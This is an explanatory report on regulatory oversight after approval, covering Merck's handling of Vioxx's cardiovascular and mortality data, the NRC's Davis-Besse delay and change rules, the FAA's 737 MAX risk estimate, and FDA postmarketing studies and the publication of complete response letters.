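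In May 2001 Merck issued a press release about Vioxx's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In a warning letter on 17 September, the FDA called that claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of VIGOR. It said Merck had presented the naproxen explanation as if it were established and had not told doctors that Vioxx itself might promote clots. The FDA ordered Merck to stop the misleading promotion and write to doctors to correct it. Although the agency had now publicly rejected Merck's account of the evidence, the label that doctors relied on still did not mention that evidence.

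The FDA and Merck agreed on a new label on 11 April 2002, after what Waxman called "extensive negotiations". The label described the VIGOR heart data and advised caution in patients with ischemic heart disease, but this information appeared under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". It also gave results from the two Alzheimer's trials, in which 21 patients on Vioxx and 35 on placebo had serious clotting events, although eight patients on Vioxx and three on placebo died from such events. The label said that the significance of all these findings was unknown. At a press conference, Merck suggested that the placebo results tempered the new precaution, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002).

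The new label came nearly 22 months after Merck submitted VIGOR, partly because the FDA could not order a company to adopt particular wording until Congress gave it that power in 2007. If negotiations failed, the agency could try to withdraw the drug's approval or argue in court that the label was misleading, but both options were slow and drastic for a drug that did relieve pain. The FDA still had some leverage, because Merck wanted to soften the stomach warning and to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. The agency approved that new use on the same day as the label, and it could have required a stronger heart warning in return.

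### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

The placebo trials that reassured doctors about clotting also contained evidence against the drug. Merck hoped that Vioxx would slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease, so it tested 25 mg a day against a placebo in 692 people with the disease (protocol 091) and 1,457 people with mild memory problems (protocol 078). On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the deaths so far from both trials and found that patients assigned to Vioxx were dying at three times the rate of those assigned to placebo.

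Merck did not send the FDA that analysis. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares it with the safety report Merck submitted three months later.

| Deaths | Vioxx, internal analysis (April) | Placebo, internal analysis (April) | Vioxx, sent to FDA (July) | Placebo, sent to FDA (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
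| Protocol 078 | 21 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Both | 34 | 12 | 29 | 17 |

The internal analysis was by intention to treat, meaning it counted all patients in their assigned group, even after they stopped taking the drug. For protocol 078, the July report counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of stopping, which gave six fewer deaths on Vioxx than the internal analysis and the same number on placebo. For protocol 091, the report extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both choices reduced the apparent danger, and together they cut the gap in deaths between Vioxx and placebo from 22 to 12. Merck told the FDA that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

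Counting only patients on treatment can be reasonable, because a death long after someone stops a drug may have nothing to do with it. But people often stop because they feel ill. If the drug is making them ill, this method leaves out some of the deaths it should detect. A reviewer needs both this count and the intention-to-treat count, which includes patients who stopped the drug and which Merck's trial plan had specified for safety.

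On 5 December 2001, FDA reviewers wrote to Merck about the excess deaths in protocol 091, which were unlikely to be chance (p = 0.026), and asked whether the trials' safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about them. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Protocol 078 had no safety monitoring board, and Merck had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. Yet slides that Merck had circulated for a meeting a month earlier, covering these two trials and a third, showed that patients on Vioxx had more than twice the risk of death by either method of counting, and both results were statistically significant.

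Protocol 078 continued until 2003. During the extra follow-up, another 20 patients assigned to Vioxx died, as did 12 on placebo. In a separate analysis of his own, Kronmal used the complete data and counted 57 deaths in the Vioxx group and 29 in the placebo group. Cancer deaths were almost equal, but 21 people assigned to Vioxx died of heart disease, compared with 6 on placebo.

Kronmal did this work for a lawyer suing Merck, and the job also gave him access to the company's files. Merck said it had later given the FDA the updated death figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. Psaty and Kronmal agree that Merck submitted intention-to-treat data in 2003, but without detailed analysis or comment. By then the trial was over and the new label had been in place for a year.

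### What pooling the trials would have shown

Merck's pooled analyses had found no significant heart risk except in comparison with naproxen. In 2009, Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues combined patient data from 30 placebo-controlled trials with more than 20,000 people and calculated what an analyst would have found on successive dates. They left out naproxen trials, so the result could not be due to naproxen. They counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events.

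| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

At the time of the advisory meeting, the pooled result was alarming but could still have been due to chance. Four months later it had reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by the time of the new label it had passed that threshold. The estimate shrank as larger trials added data, so an honest analyst in 2001 would have reported a moderate increase in risk with a wide margin of error. Even that would have undermined the claim that only the comparison with naproxen looked bad.

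Merck told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been* discloses that all the analysis's authors had worked as paid consultants for people suing the company. The result also depends on the choice of outcome, because counting deaths from any cause includes the excess deaths from the Alzheimer's trials, which Merck's clotting analyses mostly left out. Another set of trials, in patients with arthritis or back pain, gave Merck some support. By the end of 2000 these trials showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx, but nearly half the cases came from VIGOR. Comparisons with placebo in the same set showed almost no difference, though with few heart attacks and a very wide margin of error.

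Because the results differ, the size of the risk in 2001 is open to argument. The differences also show why a regulator should ask for the data and do its own pooling. Pooling requires choosing which trials, patients and events to combine, and the company had made all those choices.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug prevented colon polyps. It gave 2,587 people either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. By September 2004, 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had had confirmed clotting events, and the rate was roughly twice as high on Vioxx. The dose was an approved one, and the trial did not use naproxen.

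Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, within a week of learning the result. About two million people were taking it, and sales had reached $2.5 billion the year before. The company said the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. In VIGOR, however, the risks in the two groups had begun to diverge after about two months, though that trial used a higher dose and compared the drug with naproxen.

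Merck maintained in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) that large trials before APPROVe had shown no discernible difference in heart safety between Vioxx and placebo, and that it had withdrawn the drug in the interest of patients. Merck had drawn up a plan in 2002 for a study of heart outcomes. A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks, started soon after VIGOR, might well have settled the matter sooner than APPROVe, a trial about polyps, did.

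### David Graham's testimony

Seven weeks after the withdrawal, David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx might be the worst drug safety catastrophe in history. He and his colleagues had used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large California health provider, to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on Celebrex, a similar painkiller from Pfizer. Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as common on low doses.

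In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, Graham (2004) used those ratios to estimate nearly 28,000 excess cases in the United States. With the ratios from VIGOR and APPROVe, his estimate was 88,000 to 139,000, and he thought 30% to 40% of those people had probably died.

Such estimates multiply total drug use by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the relative risk minus one. In an invented example, patients take a drug for a combined one million years, and 10 in 1,000 would normally have a heart attack each year. A relative risk of 1.5 gives 5,000 excess cases and a relative risk of 2 gives 10,000, so a fairly small disagreement about the risk doubles the estimate. Graham's lower figure may be too low if Celebrex also raises the risk, because a comparison with Celebrex would then understate the harm from Vioxx. The higher range may be too high if naproxen gave some protection in VIGOR,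 or if ordinary patients took Vioxx less regularly than people in trials.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) gives a much larger figure, a possible 1.3 million cases worldwide. It applies APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, which assumes everybody took the drug for about as long as the trial's patients. The evidence reasonably supports an estimate of tens of thousands of American cases, but nobody can give a precise number.

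Graham also described how FDA managers had reacted to the Kaiser study that summer. He wanted to tell a conference that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change this conclusion, because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. In August the agency approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. At a meeting eight days before the withdrawal, according to Graham, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Graham blamed the FDA's structure, in which the office that approved a drug also decided how to respond to harm discovered later, and so had to admit its own mistake before it could act.

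The FDA disputed that account. Lourdes Villalba, the medical officer responsible for Vioxx, told an advisory meeting in February 2005, "We were not asleep at the wheel," the Sun Journal reported. Villalba said that reviewers had examined a great deal of data and that other studies had conflicted with VIGOR. Merck's reply, a letter to a medical journal titled *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), called any suggestion of improper conduct false. It also said the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a sales card that left out VIGOR.

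### A risk shared with other painkillers

The FDA's review after the withdrawal partly supported Graham. In a memo for the agency's files, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) wrote that the observational evidence of heart risk was most consistent for Vioxx at 50 mg, the dose Graham had wanted doctors to avoid. They found the observational evidence for 25 mg weaker, but the APPROVe trial had tested that dose against placebo.

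They also concluded that the danger was probably not confined to Vioxx. In one large trial, the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was two to three times as high on Celebrex as on placebo, although a nearly identical trial had not confirmed this. Large trials had found little difference between the newer COX-2 drugs and the older painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac. If the new drugs were riskier than placebo and about as risky as the old ones, some of the old ones probably raised the risk too. Preliminary data from another trial showed more heart attacks, strokes and deaths on naproxen than on placebo, so the FDA would not treat naproxen as safe for the heart, let alone protective.

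The memo recommended putting a boxed warning on every prescription drug in the group except aspirin and asking Pfizer to withdraw a third COX-2 drug, Bextra, which also caused severe skin reactions. The reasoning was cautious and left much unresolved, but the officials decided that waiting years for better trials would itself endanger patients, an argument they could have applied to Vioxx in 2001.

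### What the FDA could have done

The FDA could not have detected a moderate heart risk from the 1998 application, and later reports from individual doctors would not have helped much, because heart attacks are common in older people whatever drugs they take. The FDA also did not know in 2001 that Merck had calculated a threefold increase in the death rate in the Alzheimer's trials. A more determined reviewer with the same files might not have overcome these failures of evidence and disclosure.

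With VIGOR, by contrast, the FDA had the complete results and its reviewers understood them. The agency lacked the power to dictate a label or order a new safety trial of a drug already on sale, which explains some of the delay. But it could have published its own warning to doctors in 2001, and it could have asked Merck for the patient data from every placebo trial and combined them itself.

The FDA also had full authority over protocol 078, since it can halt a clinical trial that exposes patients to unreasonable risk. After December 2001 it knew that the trial had no safety monitoring board, that the ethics committees had not seen the death figures, and that a completed trial of the same dose had found significantly more deaths on Vioxx. Patients in protocol 078 kept taking the drug for more than a year after that.

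## Changes and new evidence after approval

Merck had to show that Vioxx was safe enough before the FDA would approve it, but once doctors were prescribing it, the FDA needed Merck's agreement to change the label. Regulators of reactors and aircraft face a similar problem. An approved hazard analysis describes a product at one moment. Afterwards the company alters the product, parts wear out and accidents reveal mistakes, and the agency depends on the company to report most of this. If the reports show a problem, officials have to act against a plant supplying electricity or a fleet carrying passengers, and they tend to want stronger proof than they would to refuse an application.

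### Changes a reactor owner can make without asking

Reactor owners replace equipment and revise procedures all the time. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59, which appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, determines which changes need the NRC's approval first. The owner compares each proposed change with its safety analysis report. It must apply for a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or do any of the following:

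- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report analyses, or its consequences
- more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment, or its consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the report's method of analysis

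The regulation counts these as eight criteria. The last one prevents owners from avoiding review by changing the calculation method. Suppose a slower pump would raise the calculated cladding temperature from 2,120°F to 2,210°F, which is over the limit. Without that criterion, the owner could switch to a more favourable computer model, bring the figure back to 2,120°F and install the pump without asking the regulator.

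The owner must write down why a change does not need an amendment, but it sends the NRC only a brief description and a summary. These are due at least once every 24 months, so the NRC may not learn of a misjudged change for two years. The written explanation is still valuable. Boeing did not revise its written analysis when it more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail. A rule like the NRC's would have made it explain why the consequences were no worse.

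The test applies only to deliberate changes. Another regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, covers faults that people discover. It requires owners and their suppliers to evaluate a suspected defect, normally within 60 days, but only once somebody has recognised it. After a responsible officer learns that the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company has two days to notify the NRC, which can fine officers personally for knowingly failing to report. Including suppliers helps because they may have sold the same type of faulty valve to ten other plants.

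### New aircraft under old standards

A manufacturer that changes an aircraft normally has to meet the safety standards in force when it applies for the change. The FAA's changed product rule allows older standards for changes that are not significant, for areas the change does not affect, and for cases where meeting the newer standards would add little safety or be impractical. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

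The rule is sound because manufacturers might leave old designs as they were if every improvement brought in all the modern standards, and because the older parts have decades of service behind them. But an old feature can become less safe when a new one is added alongside it. The FAA agreed that Boeing need not fully meet a modern standard for crew alerts on the 737 MAX, which lacks the central system that ranks warnings on most newer airliners. The crews in both accidents faced several alarms at once. In 2020 Congress set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without such a system. In 2022 Congress exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safeguards.

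### The FAA's estimate after the Lion Air crash

A week after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the stabilizer ran away. It called the directive an interim measure while it learned more.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed MCAS, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, including some on the ground. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years, and one pilot in 100 failing to respond properly to a false activation. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the estimate on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

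The FAA accepted the risk only until July, although the estimate is sometimes taken to mean that it accepted 15 crashes. Spread evenly over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years), 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 387, the number in service by March, would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash in that time would be roughly 2%.

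That risk is still far above what the FAA allows in a new design. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is one per 29 million flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one per billion flight hours, so by its own figures the FAA was tolerating a risk about 35 times that limit.

The figures were also optimistic, because everything depended on the assumption about pilots. The table scales the FAA's result to other failure rates.

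| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Crashes over 30 years | Chance of a crash within seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | About 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | About 69% |

By December, two crews were known to have faced repeated false activations, and one of them had lost the aircraft. Neither crew had the directive, so a failure rate of one in two was probably too pessimistic for crews who did, but the FAA was relying on the directive, a written warning, to cut that rate fiftyfold. The FAA also lacked the results of a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found the session described in at least six internal Boeing documents, and Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about it.

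In 2019, FAA administrator Steve Dickson said the agency had not grounded the aircraft because it had not known the root cause of the crash. He later wrote that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The committee never established which senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was unfamiliar with its details.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European Union did so on 12 March. Both acted because a new aircraft had crashed twice in similar ways. The FAA waited until 13 March, when flight data and wreckage indicated that the crashes might share a cause.

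### Davis-Besse and the delayed inspection

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, 69 nozzles carry control rod machinery through the vessel head, the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor. In 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in similar nozzles. A crack running around a nozzle could let the pressure inside the reactor blow the nozzle out of the head, and cooling water would escape through the hole. That August the NRC asked the owners of susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the refuelling it had planned for the end of March 2002.

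FirstEnergy argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had found no leaking nozzles. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) compares FirstEnergy's letters of September and October 2001 with the company's records.

| What FirstEnergy told the NRC | What its records showed |
|---|---|
| The narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection | Staff could inspect only 50% to 60% of the head through the existing openings |
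| No mention of obstacles | Boric acid from the cooling water covered parts of the head in 1998 and 2000 |
| "Some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000 | Photographs and video also showed corrosion |
| The deposits lay beneath leaking flanges, and no nozzle leak was visible | Deposits lay elsewhere too, and were so thick that staff could not see every nozzle |
| Staff inspected and cleaned the head in 1996 | They had not inspected every nozzle or cleaned the whole head |

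The NRC had some contrary evidence of its own. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the NRC's inspector at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the head during the 2000 refuelling. But the NRC's inspectors there did not recognise what such signs meant and did not fully pass them on. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less.

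The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on licence amendments. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse did not meet four of them, and later that it probably did not meet the fifth. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners on 21 November. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted the offer within days. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

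NRC staff had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail, and a 1 in 370 chance that the resulting leak would damage the core. Multiplying these gives a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the increase at which the agency generally refuses a licence change. Officials answered that the extension was only seven weeks and that they had allowed higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low and so uncertain that it had little value. The estimate left out corrosion because staff believed that leaking water would flash to steam and leave dry, harmless boric acid.

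In March 2002, with the plant shut down, workers found a hole in the head the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the steel to a stainless lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leaking nozzle had released 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the unidentified leakage that the NRC allowed. The company first said the cavity had grown over years. Exponent, a consultancy it hired for an insurance dispute, later concluded that the cavity could have formed in a few weeks, which would make the seven-week extension much harder to defend.

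The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had informally required absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, and that a wish to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay. The commissioners rejected both findings. Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about the nozzles before 16 February, and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He called the criticism hindsight, since nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. This is a fair defence of the crack forecast, but an inspection can also find damage that the forecast left out. The NRC later wrote that it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

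The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) announced the largest fine the agency had ever proposed: $5 million for running the reactor with a leak and $450,000 for false records, false statements and poor maintenance. The legal maximum for the leak alone was about $75 million, but the NRC took into account what FirstEnergy had lost during the two years the plant stayed shut. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that the company admitted prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The payment was meant to reflect what the company had earned from the delay. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor.

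### Whether drug companies finish their follow-up studies

After a drug goes on sale, its maker has 15 days to report any serious and unexpected reaction it learns of, and doctors and patients can also report reactions. These reports can reveal a rare and striking harm, but they are little help in detecting a moderate rise in heart attacks, like the one seen with Vioxx.

After Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA new powers in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The agency can now require a study of a serious risk after approval, order changes to safety labelling and restrict how doctors use a drug. The act also required it to build a system that searches health records for signs of harm.

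The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* contains the newest figures on required studies. The FDA announced these figures in April 2026, and they are as of 30 September 2024.

| Reason for the study | Open studies | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious safety risk (2007 act) | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Confirming the benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
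| Drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

The FDA measures delay against the original schedule, even when it has agreed that a company needs more time, which makes the figures look worse. But a study that hasn't started counts as on schedule until its start date passes. Following one year's studies gives a clearer picture. Of the 316 that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 112 (35%) six years later, and 75 (24%) were late. The FDA had released companies from another 64, usually because a study was no longer feasible or useful. The rest were awaiting review, in progress or not yet due to start.

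Most studies eventually end. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers the studies that were open when the 2007 act passed, which by coincidence also numbered 1,636. Only 34 remained open at the end of 2024. But the FDA's drug centre, which handles most of them, had released companies from about a quarter of its studies.

Outside researchers found a higher rate of late trials than the FDA did among those meant to confirm the benefit of drugs with accelerated approval. HCPLive reported that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. The FDA's 17% covers only trials still open, many of which are not yet due. According to *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023), companies faced few consequences for the delays.

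The 2007 act has not clearly made the FDA act faster, either. A study of nearly two decades of approvals, summarised by AJMC, found no significant change in how long the agency took to make its first safety-related decision about a drug after approval. The study measured time, so it does not rule out better decisions, but the power to order a study is of little help if the results arrive years late.

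### Why withdrawing approval takes more proof

In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. In 2019, the trial meant to confirm its benefit found none. A sponsor applying with that result would have had little chance of approval, but because Makena was already on sale, the FDA had to propose withdrawal and hold a hearing. The drug stayed on the market until 2023.

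Some extra caution after approval is reasonable, because patients may depend on a drug and grounding a fleet strands travellers. Few companies would build a reactor if the NRC could revoke its licence on suspicion alone. These reasons justify demanding strong proof before a permanent withdrawal, but they apply much less to a pause for inspection. At Davis-Besse, the dispute was over a delay of about seven weeks in shutting down the reactor for inspection. GAO called the situation a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, and only an inspection during a shutdown could provide it.

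The NRC at first put the burden on the companies, which had to inspect by the end of December or justify waiting. According to the inspector general, its staff then had to explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. No deadline could be justified by comparing it with the next day. An agency can avoid this argument by making the date a condition of approval, so that permission to operate lapses unless the company produces the evidence by then.

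Congress moved partway towards this for drugs in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which means the sponsor has to start enrolling patients while the agency can still refuse approval. Companies must also report progress about every 180 days.

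## Publishing what regulators found wrong with a submission

When a regulator finds a fault in a company's hazard analysis, it tells the company, but other people may never find out. The NRC publishes most of its formal exchanges with reactor applicants. The FDA kept many of its drug rejection letters confidential until 2025 and has released them irregularly since then. The FAA publishes little about how it judges aircraft safety analyses.

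### What outsiders can read

| | Reactors (NRC) | Drugs (FDA) | Airliners (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's application | Yes, without proprietary parts | No | No |
| Formal questions and answers | Yes, without proprietary parts | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reasons for approval | Safety evaluation report | Staff reviews, after approval | Selected decisions only |
| Reasons for refusal | Yes | If the drug later won approval; since 2025, some others | Not routinely |

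A reactor applicant that wants to keep part of a document confidential must ask when it submits the document. It must include a second copy without the proprietary passages and a sworn statement explaining why it keeps them secret and how disclosure would harm the company. The NRC can refuse the request. Even for a genuine business secret, NRC staff must weigh the harm to the company against the public's right to know the basis for a licensing decision. The agency separately withholds details that could help someone attack a plant.

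Under this system the company does most of the redaction. It knows best which details are valuable, but it also has a reason to mark too much for redaction, as the reactor safeguards committee found with one applicant.

The FAA publishes its orders to fix defects and the special conditions it writes when its ordinary rules don't cover a new feature. In 2007, for example, anyone could read its conditions for the lithium batteries on the Boeing 787, but not Boeing's analysis of whether the batteries met them. The FAA seldom refuses a design outright. The manufacturer keeps revising until the agency is satisfied, so the agency usually has no rejection letter to publish.

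Most of what the public knows about the hazard assessment for MCAS came from accident investigators, Congress and reporters after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2019 the passenger group FlyersRights requested the documents behind the aircraft's return to service. The FAA withheld much of the technical material as Boeing's confidential information, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2023, although FAA and Boeing officials had publicly promised transparency. Independent engineers who wanted to check the redesign therefore had to rely largely on the FAA's summary.

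For drugs, a 2007 law requires the FDA to post its reviews within 30 days of approving a product with a new active ingredient. For other approved products, it must post them within 30 days of the third public request. Wicks and Butler (2025) explain in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that these packages include any earlier complete response letters, the FDA's formal rejections. If the drug was never approved, the letter stayed private. A company planning a similar drug could therefore study rejected applications that were later fixed and approved, but not those that were never approved, which may have been more instructive.

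### The NRC's denial of Oklo's application

In March 2020 Oklo applied to build and run a very small reactor, the Aurora, at the Idaho National Laboratory. It would have produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, compared with roughly 1,000 from a conventional plant. The NRC accepted the application for review that June, denied it on 6 January 2022 and published its reasons.

The main gaps were in Oklo's description of possible accidents and its classification of safety equipment. Oklo had based its safety argument on a single worst credible accident, and the staff could not tell from the application whether it had chosen the right one. If a worse accident was possible, a low calculated dose for the chosen one would not show that the reactor was safe. The staff also needed to know how Oklo had decided which parts mattered to safety, because those parts have to meet stricter standards. They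 had asked about both subjects repeatedly. Oklo sent more material in July and October 2021, but the NRC found that it still did not have enough information for a full technical review, or even to set a schedule for one.

The NRC had concluded that it could not tell whether the Aurora was safe, and it left Oklo free to apply again. In September 2022 Oklo submitted a plan for a new round of talks with the agency before a second application. It also enlarged the design, eventually to 75 megawatts. This time Oklo had NRC staff review the first part of its application before filing, and in July 2025 Oklo reported that they had found no significant gaps that would stop the agency from accepting it. Later that year Oklo decided to seek authorisation for the Idaho plant from the Department of Energy before pursuing an NRC licence.

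Publishing the NRC's reasons for refusing Oklo's first application helped rival developers and investors. Developers could see that they had to explain how they chose which accidents to analyze, even for a novel reactor. When Oklo listed its shares in 2024, investors could read why the application had failed. The listing still raised about $300 million, so a published refusal does not necessarily ruin a young company. Oklo took more care when it returned to the NRC, but that is not evidence that publication works, because the NRC would have given Oklo its reasons anyway.

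### What drug companies said about their rejections

When complete response letters were confidential, investors, doctors and patients learned about a rejection mainly from the company. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA had access to the letters and compared them with the companies' announcements in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015).

The researchers studied all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 were for conventional drugs and 13 for biological products. The researchers divided each letter and press release into statements, sorted these into seven subject areas, and looked for statements in the press release that matched the letter.

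Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters (18%). For another 13 (21%), they issued a release that matched nothing in the letter. So for about two in five letters, the public got none of the FDA's reasons from a press release.

| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for not approving the drug | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
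| Reasons concerning effectiveness | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| Demand for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| Higher death rate among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 |

The 14% figure makes companies look somewhat worse than they were. The average letter contained 11 reasons, and a press release that left out a labelling problem and two questions about tablet coating would not have misled readers much. The omissions in the last two rows are harder to excuse, because a new trial can take years and cost more than a small company has, and doctors and trial volunteers would want to know about a higher death rate. These rows are based on few letters, though. When the FDA said in 2025 that companies conceal a demand for a new trial about 40% of the time, it was relying on 13 cases from 2008 to 2013.

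A later study by FDA staff, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. It examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to begin a review because the application was deficient. Companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons given across all of them (5%). Most of the reasons were scientific rather than clerical.

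Companies are much more open about applying for approval. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA* reports that FDA researchers found companies had announced 222 of 249 applications for new drugs and biological products. A shareholder would therefore usually hear that a drug was under review, but might hear very little about why it failed.

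### The FDA starts publishing its letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed releasing the letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later led the FDA, also supported the idea before deciding against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his explanation that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, "never industry objections."

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters (CRLs) from 2020 to 2024. Every letter concerned a product that the agency had since approved, though Commissioner Marty Makary called the policy "radical transparency". About 89% of the letters were already public in the approval packages, according to *CRLs made public* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The new database made them easier to find and search, and some approval packages had been slow to appear after the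 FDA cut the staff who post them.

The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters it had issued since 2024 for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, noted that the agency had left most clinical and statistical criticisms readable but removed most manufacturing detail.

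The FDA kept its promise fairly steadily until April 2026. On 20 April the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for a drug company it did not name, petitioned the agency to stop publishing the letters, and the releases ceased. In July a government spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech that the FDA had "temporarily paused" the policy. Days later, on 10 July, the agency posted 14 more letters. The oldest was dated 23 April, 11 weeks earlier, and the FDA posted the newest on the day its sponsor announced the rejection, Fierce Biotech reported. The FDA then said it would continue to publish "appropriately redacted" letters.

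Only three of those 14 letters raised clinical problems. The rest mostly concerned product quality and factories, and the FDA redacted some so heavily that whole sections were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice. Readers can usually see that a trial failed to show a benefit, but they may not be able to tell whether a factory had a minor record-keeping fault or serious contamination.

On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appeared to have stopped publishing these letters again. Yet by 2 December, the FDA had posted the letters it sent in mid-November to Summit Therapeutics, about a lung cancer drug, and to Capricor Therapeutics, about a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, each less than three weeks after sending it.

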